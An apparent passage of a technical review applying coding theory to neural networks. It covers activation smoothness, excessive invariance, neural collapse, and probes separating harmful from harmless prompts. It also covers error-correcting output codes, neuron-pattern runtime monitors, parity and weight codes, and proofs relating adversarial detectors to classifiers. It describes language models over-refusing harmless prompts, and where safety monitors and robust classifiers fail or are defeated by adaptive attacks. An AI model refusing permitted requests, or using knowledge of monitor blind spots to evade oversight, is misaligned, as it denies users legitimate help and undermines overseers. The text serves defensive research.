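| Johnson | 128 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
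| Simplex | 255 | 128 | 128 | 128 |

The thermometer and simplex codes both use 255 bits. The simplex code can correct any 63 errors, while the thermometer code can miss a single error. But in the simplex code, 127 is as far from 128 as from 0, so the distances don't show which numbers are similar.

In the experiments of Davies and colleagues, the network responded to all codewords within a certain Hamming distance of those it had learned. This held exactly in 93% of conditions and to within one bit in the rest. A tolerance of three bits covers the numbers within 3 of the learned one in a thermometer code, but scattered numbers in binary or Gray codes. We can therefore infer little about safety from a tolerance measured in code space until we work out which inputs it covers.

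A code can be smooth and still have a large minimum distance if it uses enough bits. Repeating each thermometer bit three times raises the minimum distance to 3 and keeps the distances between codewords in the same proportions, but it takes 765 bits. In a network, the corresponding limit is the range of the activations. If a layer places 256 doses at equal steps along a straight line, with all states within a distance R of the origin, neighbouring doses are at most 2R/255 apart. With 255 dimensions or more, an arrangement like the simplex code could place neighbouring doses about 180 times further apart.

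A monitor would work without equal steps if the state changed slowly within the safe range, jumped at the maximum dose and changed slowly again above it. A jump like the one from 127 to 128 is a fault in a code for measurements, but it would be useful where the correct treatment changes.

### Smoothness in the spectrum of activations

*Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory* (Marshall and Kirchner, 2024) proposes a way to judge how smooth a network's code is without comparing individual pairs. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which a layer's activations vary most and the variance along each. In many networks, the variance along the kth direction is roughly proportional to kᵅ, where α is negative. If the variance falls steeply as k increases, the activations vary in only a few directions and the code is redundant,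 whereas a slow fall means that the code uses many directions and can carry more information.

Marshall and Kirchner showed a network a dot moving smoothly in a circle and projected the activations onto random directions. They calculated that the expected amount of movement in these projections depends on the sum of the variances, 1 + 2ᵅ + 3ᵅ and so on, which stays finite only when α is below −1. For α = −1.5, the first thousand terms add up to 2.55, and the sum never exceeds 2.62. For α = −0.7, the sum is about 24 after a thousand terms and 208 after a million. They call a code discontinuous if its sum grows without limit.

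In an image network, α was above −1 in the middle layers and around or below −1 in the early and late ones. Training with more dropout, which randomly switches off neurons, lowered α. With 20% dropout, it stayed close to −1, as in the visual cortex of mice and macaques. Dropout encourages redundancy because a code without redundancy loses a fifth of its information at every layer with 20% dropout. After ten layers, 11% would be left, whereas a redundant code could preserve 80% of the layer's capacity throughout. In GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019, α was above −1 at every depth, which suggests an efficient code that isn't very smooth.

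This is weak evidence about minimum distance. Marshall and Kirchner estimated α from only the 10th to the 50th directions, and a real layer has finitely many directions, so "discontinuous" describes an extrapolation of the measured spectrum. The variances are also averages over many inputs, so the spectrum would hardly change if one safety-critical pair among a million prompts came to have identical states.

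### Classifiers that ignored too much

Around 2018, most research on adversarial examples concerned classifiers that were too sensitive and changed their answer after a tiny change to an image. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) drew attention to classifiers that were too insensitive and kept the same answer when the image changed in ways that mattered. They built an invertible image classifier, which loses no information about its input. Its final layer has as many numbers as the image, but the classifier uses only one per class as a score and ignores the rest.

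They took the class scores from one image and the ignored numbers from another, then ran the network backwards. The resulting picture looked like the second image but had exactly the scores of the first. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they could make images with almost any content for any set of scores this way. The classifier was about as accurate as ordinary networks, and a similar attack also worked on an ordinary one.

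This network is injective by design, so different pictures always produce different final states. But anyone who reads only the 1,000 scores can't tell the two pictures apart. Jacobsen and colleagues attribute this to the usual training objective, which rewards predicting the label from the scores on the training data. Once a few clues are enough to do that, the objective doesn't reward using the others. They propose a second objective that removes information about the label from the ignored numbers.

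Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues proved in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) that guaranteeing a classifier ignores small changes can make it miss changes that alter the correct label. For a given image, let ε* be the size of the smallest change that alters the correct label. A classifier that labels the image correctly and keeps the same answer for all changes up to some size greater than ε* must get the altered image wrong. A guarantee that covers only changes smaller than ε* avoids this error, but the classifier may then change its answer in response to larger changes that leave the correct label the same.

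Excluding both faults requires a measure of distance that always places images with the same label closer together than images with different labels. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as the classification task, because a classifier could use it to label any new image correctly by copying the label of the nearest labeled image.

They tested this on a handwritten-digit classifier with a mathematical certificate. For 87% of the test images, its answer provably stayed correct when every pixel changed by up to 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the researchers edited 50 digits by hand within this limit. For 88% of them, at least 70% of the human judges agreed on a new digit. The certified classifier agreed with the judges on only 12% of the edited images. The proof behind the certificate is correct, but it assumes that changes of this size never alter the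 digit.

Robust classifiers, which are designed to resist small changes, did worse than an ordinary one on images altered in ways that changed people's answers. On the automatically generated ones, the ordinary classifier agreed with people 51% of the time and one of the robust classifiers agreed 8% of the time. Training on slightly rotated and shifted digits reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

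The robust classifiers still scored well on normal tests because the test set contained no such edited digits. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of counting bright pixels. The count has little to do with whether a digit is an 8, but in this dataset it predicts an 8 fairly well and changes little under large disturbances. The spacing between classes in a dataset can be misleading for the same reason. Yang and colleagues found that the CIFAR-10 classes are 0.212 apart, but Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of about 0.1 reliably misled people about the class.

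Later research found excessive invariance in many more networks. In 2023, Jenelle Feather and colleagues generated images and sounds that produced nearly the same activations in a network's late layers as natural ones did, but people often couldn't recognise the generated ones. Changes to the networks made them easier to recognise, though the networks still differed from people.

### Neural collapse

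In 2020, Vardan Papyan, X. Y. Han and David Donoho described *neural collapse*, a pattern in the last layer of classifiers that explains how a network can separate some inputs extremely well and others hardly at all. It appears when training continues long after the classifier has learned to label all its training images correctly.

The average states of the classes move as far apart as possible. If there are C classes and each average is at distance r from their common centre, every two averages end up

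r√(2C/(C − 1))

apart. This is 2r for two classes and about 1.41r for a thousand. No other arrangement of C points at that distance from the centre has a larger minimum distance, and it is the Euclidean counterpart of the simplex code. Meanwhile, the states within each class move towards their average, until the differences between them are tiny compared with the distances between classes.

This would be nearly ideal for a classifier that learned to separate safe from dangerous requests, at least for requests like those in its training data. Harmless rewording would hardly move the state, and the margin between the two sets would be large. But the same process can erase any distinction the labels leave out. Suppose a classifier sorts requests by topic, the topic averages are 10 apart, and every state is within 0.1 of its average. The half-distance rule then guarantees that the topic can be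 recovered after any disturbance smaller than 4.9. The questions about 5 mg and 50 mg both belong to medicine, so their states are at most 0.2 apart, and a disturbance of 0.1 could make them indistinguishable.

A language model can't collapse completely in this way. If each of 128,000 possible next tokens is a class, the ideal arrangement needs 127,999 dimensions, but a state may have only 4,096. Most texts also have several plausible continuations, so training never makes every prediction certain and correct.

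Nikolaou and colleagues found that language models keep many differences that don't affect the answer. They gave three models translation and arithmetic prompts that differed only in the separator between question and answer, such as an arrow instead of a colon. They then measured the states at the separator, where the model is about to give the answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the states for even the closest translation prompts were 0.694 apart in the first layer and 4.202 apart in the last. For arithmetic, the smallest distance in the last layer was 8.245. Both last-layer distances are much larger than the 0.620 between the closest ordinary prompts, so a cosmetic change can move a state much further than the distance between some different texts.

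### Harmful and harmless prompts that look alike

If a harmless change can move a state by 4, distance alone can't distinguish a dangerous prompt from a safe one whose state is 4 away. It matters more whether dangerous changes move the state further than harmless ones do, or in a different direction.

*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) tested language models on closely matched descriptions that differ in an object, an attribute or a relation. Similar wording often affected the distances between representations more than similar meaning did, even in the upper layers. Directions can be more informative than distances. *Invariant Atoms* (2026) looked for directions that respond to changes of meaning but not to paraphrases, using edits such as replacing "hunting" with "sleeping" in a request about cats. On two models, the directions it found were more selective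 than those from principal component analysis. They worked less well when the edit replaced one entity with another, and one of the test sets had only ten pairs, all derived from a single sentence.

Harmless prompts that models wrongly refuse are a natural test of whether a representation separates dangerous inputs from harmless ones. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) found that these prompts produce states more similar to those of malicious prompts than normal prompts do. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) compared the last-token states of 200 such prompts with those of 200 harmful ones, after scaling all the states to the same length. The two groups were easiest to separate at layer 13, where a linear probe had an AUC of 0.858. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful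 prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The groups were less separated in deeper layers, possibly because the model is about to refuse both and its later layers mainly keep what it needs for that response. This would be a mild form of collapse onto the model's own decision rather than the correct one. At layer 13, the study's ratio of the separation between the groups to the spread within them was 0.357, whereas full collapse would make such a ratio extremely large.

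Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, used pairs of requests on the same topic with similar phrasing, one harmful and one legitimate. For example, both might concern malware, but only one asks for help spreading it. A simple probe for five models scored each request along the direction from the average harmless activations to the average harmful ones. The activations were the largest values over all tokens, rather than the last token's state. The main test had 70 pairs:

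| Training examples | Test examples | What the classifier reads | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | Broad | Activations | 0.996–0.999 |
| Broad | Matched pairs | Activations | 0.701–0.860 |
| Matched pairs | Other matched pairs | Activations | 0.980–0.995 |
| Matched pairs | Other matched pairs | Text only | 0.908–0.955 |

The first two rows show that a probe can look almost perfect because it has learned to recognise dangerous topics. The third row, which covers three of the models and uses other kinds of classifier, shows that the activations contain the finer distinction. Classifiers given only the text did nearly as well, so much of that distinction is also visible in the wording.

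The results also show why a monitor that scores one request at a time needs a margin between the full sets of harmful and harmless requests, not just within each pair. In the Llama model, the harmful request scored higher than its partner in 58 of the 70 pairs. But the threshold that Schwarz had set on the broad examples flagged all 70 harmful requests and 69 of the 70 harmless ones. If the harmless and harmful scores are 1 and 2 in one pair and 3 and 4 in another, the harmful request scores higher in both pairs, but no single threshold separates the harmful requests from the harmless ones.

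Schwarz's pairs differ in more than one word. In *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026) made the smallest edits they could to inputs for models that take an image and a question. In 57 pairs, one word of the question changes. For a picture of a railing at a cliff edge, "Can I stand behind the railing?" becomes "Can I stand beyond the railing?" In another 60, the question stays the same and a small part of the image changes, typically under 3% of its area. For example, a traffic light turns red.

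Three models classified each combination as safe or unsafe. They classified both versions correctly in 28 to 43 of the 57 word pairs and 15 to 28 of the 60 image pairs. When a model classified an unsafe image as safe, it had usually detected the change that made the image unsafe. In 61 of these 78 cases, it correctly answered a direct question about the change, such as whether the light was red.

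Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues calculated the average difference between the models' last-token states for safe and unsafe versions of an input, using only pairs that the model had classified correctly. Adding this difference to the state of an unsafe input changed the verdict to safe. When a model detected a hazard but still classified the input as safe, the states of the two versions differed along this direction by only 13% to 24% as much as in correctly classified pairs. When it didn't detect the hazard, they differed by 1% to 3% as much. These figures cover only one direction, so the complete states may have been further apart. A probe trained on the states tended to repeat the model's mistakes because it learned to predict the model's verdict rather than whether the situation was safe.

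The loss happened before the last token. The image tokens in the edited area changed as much as in correctly judged pairs, but the states of the text after the image changed only 9% to 20% as much. When the question was about what the image showed, those text states changed 75% to 85% as much. The distance between the same two images inside a model can therefore be large or small depending on the question, so a margin measured with one question may not hold for another.

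Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues restored part of the missing separation by multiplying attention by 32 from the text after the image to the 10% of image tokens that pushed most strongly towards "unsafe". The models then recognised 32 of the 59 hazards they had seen but missed when judging both images in a pair safe. They correctly judged 93 of the 180 image pairs, up from 66. The same boost in later layers recovered only one hazard.

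## Does building a code into a network give it error detection?

Ordinary training does not reliably keep safety-critical pairs of inputs apart, but a designer can build an error-correcting code into a network. Researchers have put codes into classifier outputs, neuron monitors, weights, and connections. How well this works depends mostly on when the errors occur. A code protects against errors that occur after encoding, such as memory faults. If an attacker alters an image before the network encodes it, one change can make many bits wrong, and the code's minimum distance does not limit how many.

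### Error-correcting output codes

An ordinary image classifier has one output per class and picks the class with the highest score. In the early 1990s, Thomas Dietterich and Ghulum Bakiri proposed *error-correcting output codes*, which instead give each class a codeword made of bits. One bit might be 1 for cats, dogs and trucks and 0 for all other classes. A separate yes-or-no classifier predicts each bit, and the system picks the class whose codeword is nearest to the predicted string.

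Suppose the codewords have 15 bits and a minimum distance of 7, which is possible for up to 32 classes. The system then picks the correct class whenever at most three bits are wrong. If each bit is wrong on 10% of inputs, independently of the others, the probability of four or more wrong bits is

1 − [0.9¹⁵ + 15(0.1)(0.9¹⁴) + 105(0.1²)(0.9¹³) + 455(0.1³)(0.9¹²)] ≈ 0.056.

The system therefore fails on at most about 5.6% of inputs. But if all the bits are wrong on the same 10% of inputs, it fails on all of those, so the code has not helped.

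Errors can also combine in worse ways. An input has 1.5 wrong bits on average, and four are enough for a failure. If errors always came in groups of four that moved the string towards a neighbouring codeword, up to 1.5/4 = 37.5% of inputs could fail, although each bit would still be right 90% of the time. Better bit classifiers make the contrast larger:

| How the bit errors occur | Failures if each bit is wrong 10% of the time | Failures if each bit is wrong 1% of the time |
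|---|---|---|
| Independently | at most 5.6% | at most 0.0012% |
| All bits together | 10% | 1% |
| In the worst groups of four | 37.5% | 3.75% |

### Robustness against altered images

In 2019, Gunjan Verma and Ananthram Swami reported that a classifier with an output code was still 57.4% accurate on CIFAR-10 under strong attacks that changed each pixel value by at most 0.031. In 2020, Florian Tramèr and colleagues tested the classifier with attacks adapted to its design, and its accuracy fell below 5%.

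The bits in Verma and Swami's design were far from independent, because groups of four classifiers shared many of their layers. Philippon and Gagné (2023), in *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, varied this sharing and the length of the code. These are the lowest accuracies they measured on CIFAR-10 under attacks with the same limit on pixel changes:

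| Bits | Minimum distance | Wrong bits corrected | Four classifiers share layers | Two share layers | All separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8 | 3 | 1.4% | 7.1% | 26.4% |
| 32 | 16 | 7 | 3.3% | 11.7% | 25.0% |
| 64 | 32 | 15 | 5.6% | 12.0% | 23.6% |

Separating the classifiers helped much more than lengthening the code. With separate classifiers, the 64-bit code did slightly worse than the 16-bit code, even though it can correct five times as many wrong bits. Philippon and Gagné suggest this is because the classifiers in the longer codes have more similar tasks. Any two classifiers answer questions that differ for at least three of the ten classes in the 16-bit code, but may differ for only one in the 64-bit code.

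When classifiers shared layers, the number of wrong bits on attacked images most often equaled the minimum distance. We would expect this if the attack had turned the output into exactly the codeword of another class, in which case the code could not even detect the error.

The code still had some benefit. When 16 ordinary classifiers, trained separately, voted on the class, their accuracy fell to almost zero under the strongest attacks, while 16 separate classifiers with different yes-or-no tasks kept 26.4%. Training each of these on images altered to fool it raised accuracy under one of the attacks from 26.4% to 41.6%, but lowered accuracy on normal images from 85.8% to 80.7%.

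Song, Kang and Tay (2021), in *Error-Correcting Output Codes with Ensemble Diversity for Robust Learning in Neural Networks*, show how Hamming distance can overstate the protection. In their three-class example, one classifier outputs 1 only for the first class, and another outputs 0 only for the first class. Their bits always differ, but both classifiers make the same distinction with the labels swapped, so an image that one misclassifies will probably be misclassified by the other. The Hamming distance still counts them as two bits. Song and colleagues therefore choose codes that make both the codewords and the classifiers' tasks differ as much as possible. In their own tests on CIFAR-10, this improved accuracy under attack by up to 17.4 percentage points over Verma and Swami's design.

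In a more recent design, presented in *Contrastive ECOC* (Chou and Chen, 2025), the network learns its codewords from data. Under the stronger of two standard attacks, the most robust version correctly classified 14.5% of small photographs, 35.1% of clothing pictures and 13.0% of traffic signs, compared with 0%, 7.8% and 1.8% for an ordinary classifier. On unaltered traffic signs, however, it was right only 57.9% of the time, compared with 92% for the ordinary classifier. Neither attack was adapted to the design, unlike the attacks that overturned the 2019 result, so the accuracies under attack may be too high.

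The minimum distance guarantees a correct answer with up to a certain number of wrong bits, but a guarantee about inputs also requires a limit on how many bits a change to the input can make wrong. For the 15-bit code, a designer would have to prove that no change of a given size makes more than three bits wrong on a given image. Upper Lipschitz constants for the separate classifiers could provide such a proof, and the code would help because only 12 of the 15 bits would have to be proved correct. The studies above test their designs with attacks but do not prove such a limit.

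### Monitors that store neuron patterns

Classifiers can be very confident about images unlike anything in their training data. In *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) showed 10,000 pictures of clothing to a network trained on handwritten digits. For about 4,000 of the pictures, the network gave some digit a probability of at least 95%.

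Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, proposed a monitor that reads a ReLU layer near the network's output and records 1 for each active neuron and 0 for each inactive one. After training, they run the training images through the network again and store the patterns of the correctly classified images in a separate set for each class. They then add to each set every pattern within a chosen Hamming distance of a stored one. If the distance is 1, a set containing 001 also gets 101, 011 and 000. When the network classifies a new image, the monitor warns if the image's pattern is not in the set for the predicted class.

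The monitor stores these sets as binary decision diagrams, the same kind of flowchart that Zhang and colleagues used to check small networks. Looking up a pattern takes time at most proportional to the number of neurons. The diagrams can handle about 200 neurons, so for larger layers Cheng and colleagues monitor only the neurons with the most influence on the class.

They tested 40 neurons in a network that reads digits and 21 in one that recognises traffic signs, where they monitored only the stop-sign class. The reported percentages correspond exactly to these counts, for 10,000 digit images and 240 stop-sign images:

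| Radius | Digit warnings | Misclassified digits among them | Stop-sign warnings | Misclassified images among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 766 | 82 | 79 | 8 |
| 1 | 201 | 44 | 36 | 7 |
| 2 | 60 | 19 | 17 | 7 |
| 3 | not tested | not tested | 11 | 6 |

For stop signs, the larger radius removed most false alarms and kept six of the eight useful warnings, though these numbers are very small. For digits, it removed most useful warnings too. At radius 2, only 0.6% of digit images caused a warning, and the monitor missed 100 of the network's 119 misclassifications.

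Training determines where a monitor's patterns lie, so the areas around them can overlap, unlike those around codewords. When the network misreads an 8 as a 3, the resulting pattern may be identical to one the monitor stored for real 3s, or differ from it by one bit. Increasing the radius then makes the monitor accept more errors, even though a larger minimum distance lets a code correct more.

The number of bits can also be too small for the radius. In *TERMon*, Sateesan and Dushku (2026) first tried a monitor that accepted any 24-bit pattern within 10 bits of one of five centres. They needed this radius to keep false alarms low, but it meant that each centre covered 27.1% of all patterns. Regions of radius 10 are sure not to overlap only if their centres differ in at least 21 bits, and a 24-bit code with that minimum distance has at most two codewords, so some of the five regions had to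 overlap. No radius gave useful results, and they abandoned the design.

### Later monitors

False alarms were also a problem when Cheng deployed a monitor on a laboratory race track, where a network planned a vehicle's path from camera images. Small changes in daylight could produce a new pattern and trigger an alarm. Cheng addressed this in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) by calculating how far each neuron's value could move if every input value changed by up to a tolerance Δ. If a neuron could end up on either side of its threshold, the monitor accepts both 0 and 1 for it. With ten such neurons, one training image adds 2¹⁰ = 1,024 accepted patterns.

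Cheng proves that this monitor never warns about an input whose values all lie within Δ of those of some training input. On the race track, false alarms fell from 0.62% to 0.125% of images, while the monitor detected darkness, construction sites and ice about as often as before. At ten images per second, that is one false alarm every 80 seconds instead of every 16.

This guarantee rules out certain false alarms, but it also makes some missed errors certain. If someone alters a training image by less than Δ and the network misclassifies the result, the monitor will not raise a warning, because the theorem rules out warnings for any change that small to a training image.

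Other researchers have made the patterns more detailed. The 2023 tutorial by Cheng and colleagues describes monitors that record the range of each neuron's values, or that use two bits per neuron to distinguish four ranges. With two bits, Hamming distance no longer matches the distance between ranges. If the ranges are numbered 00, 01, 10 and 11 in order, the neighbouring ranges 01 and 10 differ in both bits. The tutorial also describes a 2023 system that compares patterns on graphics processors, extends the method to convolutional layers, and was among the best detectors of unfamiliar images at the time.

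Sateesan and Dushku's final design uses a thermometer code to solve the problem of neighbouring ranges. The monitor tracks eight quantities, such as the average brightness of the image, the largest activation in one layer and the gap between the two highest class probabilities. For each predicted class, it stores the normal range of each quantity as part of a 160-bit pattern and ignores the bits that may vary within that range. In every test, checking against the pattern gave the same decision as checking the ranges directly.

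The monitor still missed most unfamiliar images. It was set to flag about 1% of normal images, and it flagged only 13.6% of photographs of house numbers, which the network had not been trained to recognise. It also missed most images that attackers had successfully altered. Other tests suggest that the eight quantities contained too little information. A different detector using the same quantities flagged 4.9% of the house numbers, and only 5.4% when given 232 quantities.

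### Unfamiliar inputs and dangerous inputs

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would not be a perfect detector of errors. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) describes a CIFAR-10 classifier that is right on 93.7% of normal test images and 80.4% of the same images at a brightness factor of 2. Given 1,000 of each, a monitor that accepts every normal image and rejects every brightened one would reject 804 images that the network classified correctly and accept 63 that it got wrong.

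Guérin and colleagues argue that researchers should judge monitors by how many wrong predictions they reject, and *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adopts this standard. A wrong prediction is also easier to define than an unfamiliar image, because anyone can check predictions against labelled test images, while nobody can say exactly how bright an image must be to count as unfamiliar. During operation the correct answer is unknown, so the monitor has to rely on indirect signs such as neuron patterns.

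A familiar activation pattern doesn't show that the input is familiar. In a ReLU network, the pattern of which neurons are on or off determines which linear formula the network applies to an input. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) notes that inputs far apart can have similar patterns, and proves that if two patterns differ in one neuron, their formulas differ by a matrix of rank one, the simplest nonzero difference. A small Hamming distance between patterns therefore means the network processes the two inputs similarly. Two requests that it wrongly treats alike could have the same pattern.

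For a language model, danger is different from both unfamiliarity and error. A request for help with poisoning dogs may resemble many texts in the training data, and the model may interpret it correctly. A harmless question in a rare dialect may produce a pattern that the monitor has never stored. To separate dangerous requests from harmless ones, a monitor needs examples of both or some other definition of danger, and a list of patterns seen in training provides neither.

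### A parity bit for neurons

Codes work much better against faults in the network itself, because the designer chooses the codebook and can specify which faults the code must tolerate, such as one broken connection. The minimum-distance guarantee then holds for the same reason as in a communication channel.

In *CodNN*, Raviv, Jain and colleagues (2020) protect neurons whose inputs are all +1 or −1. For example, one such neuron might output +1 if x₁ + x₂ − x₃ is at least 0, and −1 otherwise. For the inputs 1, −1 and 1, the sum is −1, so the output is −1. If the connection from x₂ breaks and contributes nothing, the sum becomes 0 and the output wrongly changes to +1.

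Adding a fourth input, the parity bit r = −x₁x₂x₃, to the neuron's sum fixes this. In the example, r is −1 and the sum becomes −2. Losing any one of the four inputs then changes the sum to −1 or −3, so the output stays correct. This works for all eight combinations of the three original inputs, because the sum with the parity bit is always 2 or −2.

Raviv and colleagues define the minimum distance of a coded neuron as the smallest distance between its encoded inputs and its decision threshold. A missing input uses up 1 unit of this distance and a flipped input uses up 2. They then divide by the number of inputs to get the *relative distance*, which allows a fair comparison between codes of different lengths. For a neuron with n inputs and weights of +1 or −1:

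| Method | Inputs needed | Distance | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No code | n | 1 | 1/n |
| Every input sent twice | 2n | 2 | 1/n |
| Parity bit | n + 1 | 2 | 2/(n + 1) |

For a neuron with 1,000 inputs, the parity bit adds one input, while duplication adds 1,000. Both protect against any single missing input, even one that an attacker chooses, but not against every flipped input, because a flip can move the sum exactly onto the threshold. Raviv and colleagues prove that any code that guarantees protection against a missing input needs at least n + 1 inputs for a neuron that originally has n, unless the neuron always gives the same output.

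One parity bit can serve all the neurons in a layer, because each neuron only has to add or subtract it. The method works for neurons with other weights too, but the relative distance falls as the weights grow. Raviv and colleagues leave smooth activation functions, which most language models use, as an open problem.

The parity bit protects only against errors that occur after the network computes it. If an earlier neuron produced a wrong value, the parity bit will match that wrong value. The same is true if someone altered the image before it reached the network. Raviv and colleagues suggest adding redundancy to physical objects such as stop signs, so that a sticker would cover part of a sign that already carries the code.

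### Correcting damaged weights

Faults can also change a network's weights in memory. Many protection schemes store an ordinary binary code alongside the weights or in their least important bits. In *Repair Brain Damage*, Lu, Cho and colleagues (2026) instead adjust the weights to satisfy a set of linear equations, so that the weights themselves form a code over real numbers.

Suppose, for example, that three weights a, b and c must satisfy a + b + c = 0 and a + 2b + 3c = 0. The values 2, −4 and 2 do. If a fault changes −4 to −1, the two sums become 3 and 6. The first sum is the size of the error, and the ratio of the second sum to the first is 2, which means the error is in the second weight. The computer can then subtract 3 from that weight. This is the real-number version of the checks in the seven-bit Hamming code, and it corrects any single error for the same reason.

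For a whole layer, Lu and colleagues require the last row of the weight matrix to equal minus the sum of the other rows. Without errors, the layer's outputs before the activation function then add up to zero, so checking their sum gives a quick test every time the network runs. If the test fails, the computer uses further equations and basis pursuit, here applied to sparse lists of faults instead of features, to find the set of weight changes with the smallest total size that would explain the damage.

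They tested the method on two image classifiers, with random errors that were large compared with typical weights. In a digit classifier with 200,704 weights in its first layer, accuracy hardly changed with up to 210 wrong weights. In a CIFAR-10 classifier, they protected only the last layer, which has 5,120 weights, and accuracy also stayed stable with up to 210 of them wrong, or about 4%. The method adds no weights to the network, but its equations restrict the existing ones. The CIFAR-10 layer has to satisfy 1,012 equations, which use up about a fifth of its degrees of freedom.

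These tests support the method for scattered random faults. Lu and colleagues do not calculate the minimum distance of their equations, so the experiments do not establish how many errors the code can correct in the worst case. The quick test can also miss errors that cancel. If one weight in a column increases by 3 and another decreases by 3, the outputs may still add up to zero. Random faults are very unlikely to cancel this way, but someone who knows the equations could choose changes that do.

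A monitor can detect damaged weights even if the weights aren't encoded, because large faults often produce abnormal activations. Sateesan and Dushku flipped random bits in the weights of a CIFAR-10 classifier to make 18 damaged versions. Eight lost almost no accuracy, and the monitor flagged 1.0% to 1.1% of their inputs, about the same as for the undamaged network. The other ten lost 50 to 74 percentage points of accuracy, and the monitor flagged 66.5% to 100% of their inputs. The number of flipped bits did not reliably predict the loss of accuracy. Ten flips reduced accuracy by 72.7 points in one series, while in another, 200 flips had no effect.

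Damaged weights stay damaged, so the monitor has many chances to detect them. Sateesan and Dushku raise an alarm when the monitor flags two of the last three inputs. Even for the harmful version that the monitor flagged least often, this rule gives at least a 99% chance of an alarm within twelve inputs. For an undamaged network, the chance of a false alarm in any three inputs is about 1 in 3,100. Both figures assume that flags on successive inputs are independent. Successive camera images are usually similar, so one unusual but harmless scene could cause several flags in a row.

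## Is detecting an altered input easier than classifying it?

Many monitors only have to raise an alarm, without finding the correct answer. This is easier in an ordinary code, because the same minimum distance lets a receiver detect about twice as many errors as it can correct. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the same factor of two applies to classifiers under attack. Anyone with a detector that withstands changes of size ε can use it to build a classifier that withstands changes of size ε/2. That classifier may be far too slow to run, but the result still makes many published claims about detectors hard to believe.

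### From a detector to a classifier

A detector here is a classifier that can also reject an input instead of labelling it. An attacker takes an ordinary input x, whose correct label is y, and replaces it with an altered input x̂ at most ε away. Tramèr defines three error rates:

- The *risk* is the share of unaltered inputs that the system fails to label correctly. If a detector rejects an unaltered input, that counts as a failure.
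- The *robust risk* of a classifier at distance ε is the share of inputs for which at least one version within ε gets a wrong label.
- The *robust risk with detection* is the share of inputs for which the detector either fails on x itself or gives a wrong label to some x̂ within ε. It may reject altered inputs without penalty.

Robust accuracy is 100% minus the robust risk. Without the condition on unaltered inputs, a detector could score perfectly by rejecting everything.

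Suppose a detector has robust risk β at distance ε. Tramèr's classifier runs the detector on the received input x̂ and, if the detector accepts, outputs the detector's label. If the detector rejects x̂, the classifier searches for an input x′ within ε/2 of x̂ that the detector accepts, and outputs the detector's label for x′. If there is no such input, it guesses.

To see why this works, take an input x on which the detector is robust, and let the attacker move it by at most ε/2. There are three cases:

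- The detector accepts x̂. Its label is correct, because x̂ is within ε of x.
- The detector rejects x̂ and the search finds x′. By the triangle inequality, d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε. So x′ is also within ε of x, and the detector labels it correctly.
- The search finds nothing. This cannot happen, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts x.

The classifier is therefore correct wherever the detector is robust, so its robust risk at ε/2 is at most β. It is also at least as accurate as the detector on unaltered inputs, since it copies every label the detector gives.

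Tramèr compares this to minimum-distance decoding, with ordinary inputs as codewords and altered inputs as received strings. In the seven-bit Hamming code, a detector rejects 0111000, and a search of the strings one bit flip away finds a single codeword, 0111100. For images, the search may find many inputs that the detector accepts, but they all have the correct label, so any of them can be used to classify the altered image.

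### From a classifier to a detector

The converse also holds, with some conditions. Tramèr turns a classifier with robust risk β at ε/2 into a detector with robust risk at most β at ε. The detector labels an input only if the classifier gives the same label to everything within ε/2 of it.

Suppose the classifier is robust on x and the detector accepts some x̂ up to ε away. The point halfway between them is within ε/2 of both. The classifier labels this point correctly because it is close to x. It must give x̂ the same label, or the detector would have rejected x̂, so the label of x̂ is correct.

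Tramèr states this for any measure of distance, but the proof needs a point halfway between two inputs, which doesn't always exist. The seven-bit code is a counterexample. Its decoder corrects any single flipped bit, and therefore every change of up to 1.5 bits, because a bit can't be partly flipped. But no detector can catch every change of 3 bits, because three flips can turn one codeword into another. The problem hardly arises for images, because averaging two images gives a point halfway between them.

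The converse also lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs, to the classifier's robust accuracy, because the detector rejects any input that lies too close to another class. The most robust CIFAR-10 classifier in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) labels 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, and 75.28% under attacks that change each pixel value by up to 8/255, the limit of 0.031 used in the experiments described earlier. A detector built from it for changes of up to 16/255 would label only about 75% of unaltered images correctly and would reject another 18% that the original classifier labels correctly.

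A classifier with a certificate can do this check quickly, by proving that its label stays the same within a given distance of the input. But the proof sometimes fails even when the label is constant, so a detector that relies on this proof rejects more inputs than necessary.

### What a slow classifier can tell us

A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. If each can move by up to four steps of 1/255 in either direction, there are about 10²⁹³¹ images to search. A faster search might find an image that the detector accepts, and its label would be just as reliable. But no known efficient method is guaranteed to find one when the detector is a neural network.

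However, the construction needs no new training data, because it uses the finished detector unchanged. Results about how much data a robust classifier needs at a given distance therefore also apply to detectors at twice that distance, as do proofs that some tasks force a trade-off between ordinary and robust accuracy.

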